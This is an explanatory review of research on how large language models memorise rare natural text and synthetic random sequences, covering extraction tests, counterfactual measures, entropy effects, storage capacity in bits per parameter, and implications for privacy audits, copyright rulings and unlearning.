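# Memorisation of rare natural text and synthetic sequences in large language models, and whether they are stored differently

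## What does it mean for a language model to memorise a sequence?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words, word pieces or single characters, and it learns by training on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. Models sometimes show verbatim memorisation, which means they reproduce a training sequence word for word because it was in the training data. For example, production models can recite much of the first Harry Potter novel after a prompt of a few tokens from its opening chapter, according to *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026).

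Language models can memorise synthetic sequences as well as natural text such as novels. To test this, researchers add made-up sequences, such as strings of random tokens, to the training data and check afterwards whether the model can repeat them. It often can if a sequence was repeated enough times in training. It is harder to say whether the model stores random tokens in the same way as a page of a novel, and the answer depends on how we define "memorise", "natural" and "stored".

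### Prediction and training

Given some tokens, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. To measure how badly a model predicts a text of n tokens, researchers average the negative logarithms and call the result the loss:

loss = −(1/n) × [log₂ P(t₁) + log₂ P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log₂ P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

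With logarithms to base 2, loss is measured in bits. A token's loss is one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if the probability was 1/1,024. On a perfectly memorised text, the loss falls to nearly zero once there are enough opening tokens to identify the text.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The training program runs a batch of text through the model, computes which direction of change in each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) would reduce the loss, shifts every weight a small step that way, and moves on to the next batch. The procedure does not separate learning English grammar from learning one person's phone number, since both reduce the loss, and it reserves no part of the network for any particular passage. A repeated passage pushes the weights in roughly the same direction each time, but the batches of other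 text in between push them in other directions and may undo the effect. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that models can forget inserted texts when training continues without them.

### The parts of a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer of the network adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it and writes to it, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

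h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the current position into probabilities for the next token.

The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. For example, a head can copy a character's name from forty tokens earlier to the point where the name is about to appear again. Which positions a head reads from and what it copies depend on separate sets of learned parameters.

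The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers, work on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) relays a comparison between these layers and a key-value memory. Each neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern in the residual stream. Its outgoing weights hold a vector, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly it responds. This comparison suggests that MLP layers are a natural place to store a memorised phrase, though attention heads also have trainable weights and could store part of it. Because all the contributions add up, a correct prediction can come from many small ones, none of them decisive.

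### Extractability

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a usable test of memorisation. A sequence is extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it by greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token) when prompted with a k-token string that precedes it in the training data. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

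Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) set k at 32 in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. One of their examples is a passage on summary judgment from a US court opinion. They count 86 duplicates of the passage in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte open collection of training text. They take 64 tokens of the passage and give the first 32 to a model. They add the model's most probable next token to the end of the prompt and run the model again, repeating this until there are 32 new tokens. The passage is extractable only if all 32 match the opinion.

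Carlini and colleagues ran a version of this test with 50-token continuations on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, using a sample chosen to over-represent repeated text. A tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points. The share also rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of prompt and 65% when given 450. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised a text, because a longer prompt might have produced it.

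Wei and colleagues have since corrected the finding on copies. They trained matching models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the same texts inserted the same number of times, and found that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. A password that occurs once in a small corpus is therefore memorised more strongly than the same password occurring once in a large corpus.

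### Exact continuation without storage

An exact continuation suggests memory because a model is unlikely to produce one by luck. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that their models' top choice was right for between 28% and 50% of tokens in unseen text. Even at 50%, if the hits were independent, a model would get 32 tokens in a row right only about once in four billion attempts.

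The arithmetic no longer holds when each token follows from the ones before it. One of the extractable sequences that Prashanth and colleagues list is a run of numbers from 181 to 202. A model can continue from 191 to 192 whether or not that run was in its training data. Another is a series of headings for the Turkish Third Football League, each one season later than the last. Both sequences occur in the Pile and pass the test, but a model can produce them without storing a copy.

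A model can complete some predictable sequences without having memorised them. To estimate how many, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model family with different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The ones it completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. GPT-2's training text also came from the web, so it may have memorised some of that 6% too.

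In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected the sequences that a model could complete, deleted every exact occurrence of them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and overlapping fragments had survived the deletion, and when the researchers also removed partial matches, the figure fell to around 1%. The model had therefore probably memorised most of the 40% from those near-duplicates and fragments, and completed the rest by continuing patterns or counting. Liu and colleagues use "completion" for producing the exact continuation of a sequence, and "extraction" for doing so when the sequence was demonstrably in the training data. Even extraction does not show what the model would have produced if it had not been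 trained on the sequence.

### Comparison with a model that lacked the text

The direct way to settle that is to train a model without the sequence and look. Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual memorisation of a text x as a difference of two averages:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" scores a document by how much more accurately models predict it when it was in their training data than when it was not. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top choice is right. The paper uses 400 small models per dataset, each trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so that every document was seen by only some of the models. A press notice set entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a recipe for wonton soup scored 0.58. Notices about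 stock options scored under 0.04. A website had generated them from a template, changing only the company and the figures, so a model could learn the template from other notices.

A software licence with thousands of copies scores close to zero on this measure because deleting one copy makes almost no difference, although the model may well be able to recite it. For heavily repeated text, the comparison makes sense only if all the copies are removed together. Very hard texts also score low, because even models trained on them failed to learn them.

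Training hundreds of large models is infeasible, so later studies compare pairs of models. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, started from one saved state of a model and continued its training twice on the same data, inserting chosen sequences in only one run. The control model, trained without the insertions, also correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the treated model reproduced from memorised sequences. A model may therefore produce some tokens in a memorised sequence without having memorised them. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of larger models, at one and eight billion parameters (weights), and inserted each text between 0 and 256 times.

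### Which sequences researchers compare

Ordinary prose is at one end of the range. Huang and colleagues inserted 256-token extracts from web pages that postdate the Pile, while Wei and colleagues used passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books and from Wikipedia articles on recent events. Boilerplate comes next, including licences, statutes, liturgy and the standard text that recurs across web pages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched the training data of OLMo-2-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, for documents that the model could complete exactly, and licences and other boilerplate were prominent among them.

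Sequences at the other end have no regularities for a model to exploit. Larger models need fewer presentations to memorise a sentence, but they are also better at predicting language, and the two effects are hard to tell apart with real sentences. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* therefore uses random strings of zeros and ones. Huang and colleagues took a middle course by shuffling the tokens of their web extracts, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys nearly all of the order.

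These sequences do not fit on a single scale from "natural" to "synthetic", because random strings also occur naturally. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, collected cryptographic hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses from standard training corpora. An Ethereum address amounts to 160 random bits, yet people post such addresses on forums and in code for ordinary reasons. The Pile's validation and test sets, about 0.2% of the collection, contain 293 of these natural identifiers. UUIDs, the long codes that software uses to label records, are similar. Such identifiers are natural in origin but are not natural text in the usual sense, because they lack the regularities of language.

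Synthetic text can also be predictable. Most of the wording in the synthetic biographies that Wei and colleagues inserted comes from a template, which a model can learn, although it cannot guess the UUID in each one.

The number of copies is a separate property of a sequence. A hash may appear in one file or in thousands of copies of the same file, and a researcher can plant a random string once or a thousand times. The number of copies can also differ from the number of times a model trains on a sequence. Zhang and colleagues made 60 passes over their training data, so their model trained 60 times on a document that had only one copy. In this literature, "rare" can mean either that a text has few copies or that it is made up of uncommon tokens. A page of everyday words can be rare in the first sense without being rare in the second.

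| Sequence | Origin | Could a model predict it without having trained on it? | Copies in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from an obscure novel | natural | in part | few |
| Widely used software licence | natural | in part | very many |
| Index that counts upwards | natural | almost entirely | often few |
| Hash in one code file | natural | only its format | one or a few |
| Template biography with a UUID | synthetic | the template, not the UUID | researcher decides |
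| Shuffled web text | synthetic | hardly at all | researcher decides |
| Random tokens | synthetic | no | researcher decides |

A study that compares licences with random strings may vary three things at once: whether the text is natural or synthetic, how predictable it is, and how often it is repeated. It is then impossible to tell which of them produced the result. Statistics on what models memorise from ordinary training data have the same problem. In most of the models examined in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), structured text made up the largest share of memorised sequences, ahead of free-form prose. That may be because structure makes a text easier to memorise, or because people copy structured text more often. Prashanth and colleagues try to separate such causes by sorting memorised text into recitation (much repeated), reconstruction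 (predictable from a pattern) and recollection (neither).

### What "stored differently" could mean

A model that has memorised both a sonnet and a hash might store them differently, for example in different components. Recall of the sonnet could depend on attention heads in the early layers, and recall of the hash on MLP layers further up. Researchers look for such differences by localisation, which means finding the neurons, heads or weights that recall depends on. They often use ablation, which means switching off part of the model to see what it stops doing.

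The computation could differ even where the components are the same. An MLP layer might simply look up the next character of the hash from the characters before it. For the sonnet, the same layer might supply only a few unusual words, while the mechanisms that handle grammar and metre in any poem produce the rest. Huang and colleagues frame the dispute over verbatim memorisation in similar terms, as a question of whether the network has weights or mechanisms dedicated to recalling particular texts, or rebuilds those texts with features it learned for language in general.

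The difference could also be in the number of bits that the weights must hold. Thirty-two random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry about 500 bits. If a model without the sonnet in its training data already predicts it at an average of 4 bits a token, then 32 tokens of the sonnet require only 128 bits. This difference would not show where in the network the bits are stored. Evidence of a difference in one of these senses is not evidence of a difference in the others, and treating it as though it were causes a good deal of confusion.

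### Why the answer matters

Much of the private information people worry about consists of unpredictable strings such as phone numbers, passwords and account identifiers. Auditors often estimate the risk that a model will leak these strings by planting canaries, which are synthetic sequences added to the training data as a test. Such an audit is informative only if the model treats real secrets the same way as canaries.

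Whether a model stores its training text has also become a question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in the models behind ChatGPT were physically fixed there, and that this counts as reproduction under copyright law. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court inferred memorisation by comparing the lyrics with the output of simple prompts, without knowing what the training data were. That inference is reasonable for a distinctive lyric but would be much weaker for a standard contract clause. OpenAI has appealed, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*. The same court has since ruled against the music generator Suno, likening memorisation in a model to the lossy compression of a JPEG or MP3 file. That reasoning directly contradicts a British ruling in a case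 brought by the picture agency Getty, as The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out.

Of the engineering tasks, removing memorised text depends most directly on how the model stores it. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and rightsholders may want a text removed from an existing model. If particular neurons held the text and did little else, an engineer could switch them off with little harm to the model's other abilities. If recall uses the same components as general language ability, a condition called entanglement, deleting the text would damage the model, and the damage could well be greater for a page of prose than for a string of random tokens.

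## Are natural passages or artificial strings memorised after fewer repetitions?

A model already trained on a lot of English usually memorises new English prose after fewer repetitions than random or shuffled text. The direct comparisons date from 2023 and 2024 and used models of at most 13 billion parameters, which is small today. Work from the same period also found that, among random strings, models memorise the most unpredictable ones fastest. The two findings are compatible, even though prose is more predictable than random text, because they concern different kinds of unpredictability.

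### Recall after one, two and three exposures

*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) reports the simplest comparison. Orhan trained each of 19 pretrained models from four families, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on a set of study items for one, two or three passes. In one condition, the items were 600 English sentences from blog posts too recent to be in the models' original training data. In another, each item was 25 words drawn at random from the vocabulary of *Moby-Dick*. For the third, Orhan made random strings by scrambling the word order of ordinary sentences and then the letters within each word.

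Models needed roughly one fewer exposure to memorise sentences than to memorise random words or random strings. The recall test gave a model the first half of an item and scored its attempt at the rest. Perfect recall scored 1, and getting nothing right scored about 0.5 because the prompt counted towards the match. After one exposure, no model came close to perfect recall of any kind of item. After two, the best models recalled the sentences very well but were still near chance on random words and random strings. After three, most models recalled the sentences almost perfectly, and the best also did well on both kinds of random item.

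Two or three exposures is probably close to the minimum, because Orhan searched for the learning rates and batch sizes that gave the best memory, in about 20,000 runs across all the experiments, and the models trained only on the study items between exposures. A random string also has more tokens than the sentence it came from, since tokenisers usually give a common word a single token but break scrambled letters into many. This difference in length may explain some of the advantage of prose.

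GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, also retained prose for longer than random text. Orhan gave it three exposures to blog sentences, random words and random strings, then continued training it on news sentences. Recall of all the items fell steeply over the first ten or so updates. By then, recall of the random words and strings had dropped to chance, while recall of the blog sentences declined slowly and was still above chance after 100,000 updates. GPT-J still had a lower loss on the random word sequences it had studied than on new ones, although it could no longer reproduce them.

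### Original and shuffled web pages

Huang and colleagues avoided the problem of length by shuffling tokens, so that each artificial text contained the same 256 tokens as its original. Their setting was also closer to real pretraining, because they mixed the texts into the ordinary training data of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, with one occurrence per 50,000 or per 10,000 examples. They started from checkpoints (saved states of a model) taken after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on each text 40 times, and one with 2.8 billion on each text 20 times. They then prompted the models with extracts of 8 to 64 tokens and recorded the longest run that a model continued exactly, up to 64 tokens.

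In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the models on average reproduced longer runs of the original passages than of the shuffled copies. The larger model at 10,000 steps was an exception, which they do not explain. Either result was plausible beforehand. Shuffled text is full of odd token combinations that occur nowhere else, which could help a model identify the right memory. Prose starts with a lower loss, so the model has less left to learn.

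Later checkpoints memorised longer runs of both kinds of text, and the larger model needed only half the repetitions to memorise more than the smaller one. Huang and colleagues suggest that more pretraining helps even with shuffled tokens because models may learn a general way of storing arbitrary sequences from random-looking training data, such as web addresses, UUIDs and the digits of π.

Orhan found weak evidence of the opposite trend. A version of GPT-J trained on 0.04% as many tokens as the original was better at recalling random items in some tests. The difference was small and came from one pair of models with different training set-ups, so the trend across Pythia checkpoints is better evidence.

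### How a model memorises a random string

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, studied random strings on their own, because a model can predict their tokens better than the underlying frequencies allow only by memorising them. A typical string had 1,024 tokens, each a lower-case letter drawn independently from an alphabet of 2, 4, 7, 13 or 26 letters. The team trained Pythia, Phi and Llama-2 models on one string for 100 passes. After each pass, they measured how often the model's top choice for the next letter was right, given the true letters up to that point.

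Accuracy rises in two stages. In the guessing phase, the model learns which letters the string uses. Its probabilities shift from the whole vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens to those letters, and spread almost evenly over them. Accuracy then levels off at what random guessing among the letters would achieve, which is 50% for two letters and about 4% for 26. Pythia-1B, with a billion parameters, reached this plateau after about eight passes. In the memorisation phase, the probabilities at each position concentrate on the correct letter, and accuracy climbs towards 100%. The model learns the positions in no particular order, so it may learn a letter near the end before one near the beginning.

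Llama-2 models appear to skip the guessing phase. They can work out the alphabet from about 100 letters of the string, without any training on it, so they start at the plateau. With an arbitrary selection of tokens in place of the letters, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 went through a guessing phase like the other models.

Strings with small alphabets are easier to guess at first but take far longer to memorise. A model guesses half the letters correctly when a string uses only two. After 100 passes, Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B had not fully memorised the strings that used two or four letters, while those that used 13 or 26 were the first to reach full accuracy. To find out whether the number of letters or the entropy was responsible, Speicher and colleagues made strings that used all 26 letters but had enough a's to match the entropy of the smaller alphabets. These strings took just as long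 to memorise as the ones with smaller alphabets, so entropy was the cause. A string at 4.7 bits per letter took fewer passes to memorise than one of the same length at 1 bit per letter.

A further experiment suggests why. The researchers split the text before a given letter into a local prefix (the last few letters) and the global context (everything earlier). They kept the prefix and replaced the global context with fresh random letters from the same alphabet. Once Pythia-1B had memorised a string from a large alphabet, a prefix of less than 5–10% of the string was enough for it to predict almost every next letter. Neither the exact letters in the global context nor their number mattered. But accuracy fell when the researchers filled the global context with a single repeated letter, and fell drastically when they removed it. The model seems to use the global context to identify the type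 of string and the local prefix to find its place in the string.

A short prefix is more likely to identify a unique position in a string when the alphabet is large. In a string of 1,024 letters drawn from 26, a given run of three letters has about a one in 17 chance of turning up somewhere else. With two letters, a run has to be 14 letters long to be that distinctive. This would explain why high-entropy strings are easier to memorise. Speicher and colleagues offer it as a starting point, but say they have no theory that accounts for all their results.

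These experiments use far more concentrated repetition than pretraining does. When the researchers mixed the string into batches of Wikipedia text, more Wikipedia text slowed memorisation, but both phases remained and low-entropy strings were still harder to memorise. Pretrained models memorised faster than untrained ones, consistent with Huang and colleagues' results for later checkpoints, and training on other random strings made them faster still.

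### Two kinds of unpredictability

The two results do not conflict, because the teams varied different properties of the text. Speicher and colleagues varied the entropy of token frequencies, which is high when a string draws evenly on many different tokens, in any order. Huang and colleagues shuffled web pages, which leaves the token frequencies and therefore this entropy unchanged, but makes each token much harder to predict from the ones before it.

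Varied tokens and predictable order plausibly both help. If the tokens are varied, a few of them are enough to identify the position in the text. If the order is predictable, the model already gets many tokens right and has to memorise only the rest. Prose has both advantages, shuffled prose has only variety, and a random string of a's and b's has neither. Speicher and colleagues concluded more broadly that less guessable strings are easier to memorise. That holds among random strings but not when they are compared with prose, and Speicher and colleagues describe the extension to natural language as an open problem.

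Some evidence counts against the claim that predictable order helps. In one test, Speicher and colleagues gave every letter a favoured successor, up to 64 times as likely as any other letter, while keeping the overall letter frequencies equal. The models guessed these strings better but finished memorising them at about the same time as the others. Two things probably explain why prose behaves differently. First, a pretrained model has already learned the regularities of English, whereas the favoured pairs were new to the models. Second, a model finishes memorising a string only when it gets every exception right, and the exceptions remain hard however predictable the rest is. Huang and colleagues instead measured the longest exact run, which correct guesses can extend well before the whole text is memorised.

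Orhan found that the sentences one model recalled perfectly after a single exposure had been no more probable beforehand than the rest, but were shorter on average. Differences in predictability between English sentences may be too small to affect memorisation much, even if the difference between English and scrambled letters does affect it.

In the more recent *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, Álvarez Lucendo (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on 250 passages from Wikipedia and 250 random sequences. The models took their token and position embeddings from GPT-2 and learned everything else from these 500 sequences, so they started with almost no knowledge of English. They memorised the Wikipedia passages first when the random sequences consisted of digits, but memorised the random sequences first when those drew on 1,000 or 10,000 different tokens. This confirms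 Speicher and colleagues' ordering among random strings and also shows that models can memorise random strings before prose if the strings are varied enough.

Álvarez Lucendo proposes that a prefix must distinguish its sequence from all the others in the training data, and that rare tokens do this best. Álvarez Lucendo tested this by fixing the information in the prefix at 240 bits and varying the number of tokens, from 120 with four possible values each to 24 with 1,024 possible values each. The continuations were equally random in every case, but models memorised them faster when the prefix had fewer, more distinctive tokens. Similar changes to natural text made no detectable difference, perhaps because prose already contains so many clues that identify the passage.

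Orhan's random words came from a vocabulary of about 19,000, so they were at least as varied as Álvarez Lucendo's random tokens, but the pretrained models still recalled sentences after fewer repetitions than random words. The most likely reason is that a pretrained model can already predict most of a piece of prose, which makes it easier to memorise. No experiment has followed both kinds of text through pretraining to find when prose becomes easier to memorise than random text.

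The answer also depends on what counts as memorising. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, several of whom also worked on the random-string study, propose a measure that subtracts what a model could have predicted from the language alone:

contextual memorisation = (best loss without training on the string − current loss) / best loss without training on the string

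The contextual measure counts a string as memorised once its score is above zero. Ghosh and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on strings from artificial grammars, some of low entropy and some of high entropy, and stopped when it predicted unseen strings best. When they counted a string as memorised if its loss was below a fixed threshold of 0.2, the model had memorised nearly all of the low-entropy language and none of the high-entropy one. By the contextual measure, it had memorised nearly every string in the high-entropy language but only some of those in the low-entropy one.

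The same reversal appears in Huang and colleagues' data. The models recited longer runs of prose, but on the texts they memorised, their predictions improved faster for the shuffled copies than for the originals. Models can recite prose after fewer repetitions partly because there is less in it that they have to memorise.

### The "Entropy-Memorization Law"

In *Entropy-Memorization Law*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a general rule linking entropy to recall. They sampled hundreds of thousands of passages from the training data of two OLMo models, prompted each model with 100 tokens, and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the true next 50. They call this count the memorisation score, although a high score means poor recall. For single passages, the score correlated only modestly with the entropy of the passage's tokens (0.58). When they pooled all the passages with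 the same score and calculated the entropy of each pool, the correlation rose to 0.97 for one model and 0.95 for the other, and higher entropy went with worse recall.

*Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the published version, extends the result to more model families and replaces "law" with "linearity". It also states that the relationship cannot predict how well a model will recall individual sequences.

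Even for sets of text, the rule does not explain the results of the repetition experiments. An original web page and its shuffled copy have identical token frequencies, so a measure based on those frequencies gives both the same value, yet models memorise one better than the other. For random strings, the rule holds in the guessing phase, when accuracy is higher on low-entropy strings, but fails in the memorisation phase, when accuracy becomes higher on high-entropy strings. Since most passages in a large corpus occur only a few times, the OLMo results may largely reflect how well the models guess.

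A check in the published version supports that reading. The team ran the same procedure on test questions released after the model's training and got a correlation of 0.97. The model cannot have memorised those questions, so such a straight line is not evidence of memorisation. However, the line for training data had a different slope and starting point, and the team uses the starting point to judge whether a model trained on a given dataset.

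Pool size may also explain some of the correlation. Passages with near-perfect recall are exponentially rarer than passages with poor recall, so their pools are much smaller. A smaller pool contains fewer distinct tokens, which lowers its maximum possible entropy. When the team divided each pool's entropy by this maximum, the correlation reversed to −0.91.

The variety of continuations that follow a prefix in the training data is probably a better guide to memorisation than token frequencies. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that memorisation is less likely when the same prefix continues in many different ways. This variety does distinguish prose from text with randomly ordered tokens, and its effect fits Álvarez Lucendo's finding that distinctive prefixes speed up memorisation.

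### Copies, corpus size and timing in full pretraining

The older experiments either trained existing models further on the added text or trained new models on very little else. Wei and colleagues inserted texts into complete pretraining runs for their *Hubble* models, where these texts made up no more than 0.08% of the data. They inserted no shuffled passages, so the models can't be used to repeat the comparison between prose and random text. But they did insert book passages and template biographies into the same models' training data, at the same numbers of copies.

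How many copies of a passage a model needs to see before it counts as memorised depends on the test. For the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to measurably lower the model's loss on it, but tests of exact continuation showed no effect until there were 16. After 16 copies of a biography, the same model filled in a missing detail correctly nearly every time when given most of the text, but did much worse when given only the person's name.

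The biography test measures recall of facts, which does not require exact repetition. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies. At high numbers of copies, the larger of these models was better at supplying details from a name alone than the model trained on exact duplicates.

Comparing losses puts passages and biographies on the same scale. The figures below are for the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the probability that an inserted text has a lower loss than a text of the same kind that was not in the training data, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

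| Copies inserted | Passages from unpopular books | Template biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Biographies become distinguishable after fewer copies than book passages do, but this does not prove that the model memorises them faster. Biographies from one template probably have similar losses to begin with, so a small drop stands out. Some book passages are much harder to predict than others, which makes a small drop harder to detect.

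Wei and colleagues found that a book's popularity made no difference to how easily the one-billion-parameter model memorised its passages, and only a slight difference for the larger model. They had expected models to memorise passages from popular books more easily, because the rest of the training data discusses those books more.

Corpus size and the timing of the insertions mattered much more. A larger corpus reduced memorisation of nearly every kind of inserted text. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies over the whole run.

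These results confirm, at a larger scale, the older findings that bigger models need fewer copies and that models forget texts that stop appearing. They also explain why neither prose nor random text needs a fixed number of repetitions. Orhan's models needed two or three exposures in immediate succession, while a *Hubble* model could train on a passage 16 times, with billions of other tokens in between, and still not reliably distinguish it from an unseen one.

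The UUIDs in the biographies are *Hubble*'s closest equivalent to planted random strings. Wei and colleagues report that models memorise UUIDs, email addresses and occupations differently from the other attributes, and that a model may retain one fact from a document while losing another. Predictability alone does not explain this grouping, since an occupation is an ordinary phrase and a UUID is random. The form of the test probably matters too. A model can pick the right UUID from a list by giving it a slightly higher probability than the other options, but it must get all 32 characters right to write the UUID out. The two tasks are much closer in difficulty for a nationality, which may be a single word.

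## How many bits does each kind of sequence take up?

A model has to store many more bits to memorise a random sequence than to memorise prose. This measure is separate from the number of repetitions, which shows how quickly a model memorises a sequence. A string of random tokens needs roughly five times as many bits as an equally long passage that a good language model predicts at 3 bits a token. How much a model has stored about a particular real text is harder to determine, because it depends on how well the model could have predicted the text without memorising it.

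### Memorisation as compression

A language model can be used to compress text. If two people have the same model, one can send the other a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives the text. This number is the text's codelength, which equals the average loss per token, in bits, multiplied by the number of tokens. A model that has memorised an English text gives it a short codelength, but any model that has learned English also shortens the text's codelength to a lesser extent.

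Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two effects with a reference model, which knows the language but not the particular text. They define unintended memorisation as the bits that the trained model saves beyond those the reference model already saves:

unintended memorisation of x = max(0, [−log₂ p_ref(x)] − [−log₂ p_model(x)])

The first bracket is the codelength of x under the reference model, and the second is its codelength under the trained model. If the trained model predicts x no better than the reference does, the score is zero. The underlying definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the text. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so Morris and colleagues approximate it with log probabilities.

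A sequence of 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes up about 999 bits. Each token carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, and knowledge of language doesn't reduce the total. If a reference model predicts 64 tokens of prose at 3 bits each, the passage has a codelength of 192 bits. The 3-bit figure is illustrative, since real prose varies a good deal. By this measure, a model can store at most those 192 bits about the passage. Knowledge of the language accounts for the 807-bit difference between the two sequences.

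| 64-token sequence | Bits to store | Number that would fit in a model with a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 999 | about 3.6 million |
| Prose at 3 bits a token (illustrative) | 192 | about 19 million |

The last column assumes that a model can hold 3.6 bits per parameter, which is Morris and colleagues' estimate, and that it uses all of that capacity for these sequences. A real model also has to store the language itself, so the prose figure overstates how much prose it could memorise.

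Exact recall takes slightly fewer bits than the table lists. Under greedy decoding, a model always produces the right token if it gives that token more than half the probability, so it can leave almost one bit per token unstored. It therefore needs to store only about 128 bits for the prose or 935 for the random sequence, which raises the ratio of random to prose from five to about seven.

For real text, the reference has to be a good language model. A general-purpose file compressor such as zlib is a poor substitute. In their work on data compressibility, Huang and colleagues found that zlib's compression rate correlated only weakly with recall errors across their pools of passages (−0.26).

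### How much random data a model can hold

When tokens are uniformly random, the reference is exact and a model has nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style transformers on sets of 64-token sequences drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence carried exactly 704 bits. The models memorised small sets almost completely. As the sets grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues take this value as the model's capacity.

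| Precision of the weights | Bits used to represent each weight | Measured capacity, bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 16 | 3.51 |
| float32 | 32 | 3.83 |

Doubling the number of bits in each weight raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. The published version, *How much can language models memorize?* (2026), keeps the overall estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

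These figures are lower bounds, because a model might store more with longer or better training. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement by training all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters. They got 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Other set-ups give lower values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in very small transformers trained on random labels. Allen-Zhu and Li tested recall of facts from synthetic biographies and measured 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each one 100 times. A lower capacity would reduce both counts in the first table by the same factor, so the ratio between random tokens and prose would not change.

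In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned their models too little to find the true storage limit. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, with up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The model width (how many numbers represent each token) needed to recall every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This does not mean that a weight can hold unlimited information, because the embedding table, which stores a list of learned numbers for each token, also grew with the dataset. The attention and MLP weights grew far too slowly to hold all the facts, so the embedding table must have held much of the information.

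Basareh and colleagues also found that models of a given size could memorise more facts when some followed from others. For example, marriage is a symmetric relation, so "A is married to B" implies "B is married to A".

Pretraining on English doesn't increase capacity for random sequences. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights, on frozen models. Once they let training adjust the scale of the outputs, adapters on a model with random weights stored slightly more than adapters on a model pretrained on Wikipedia.

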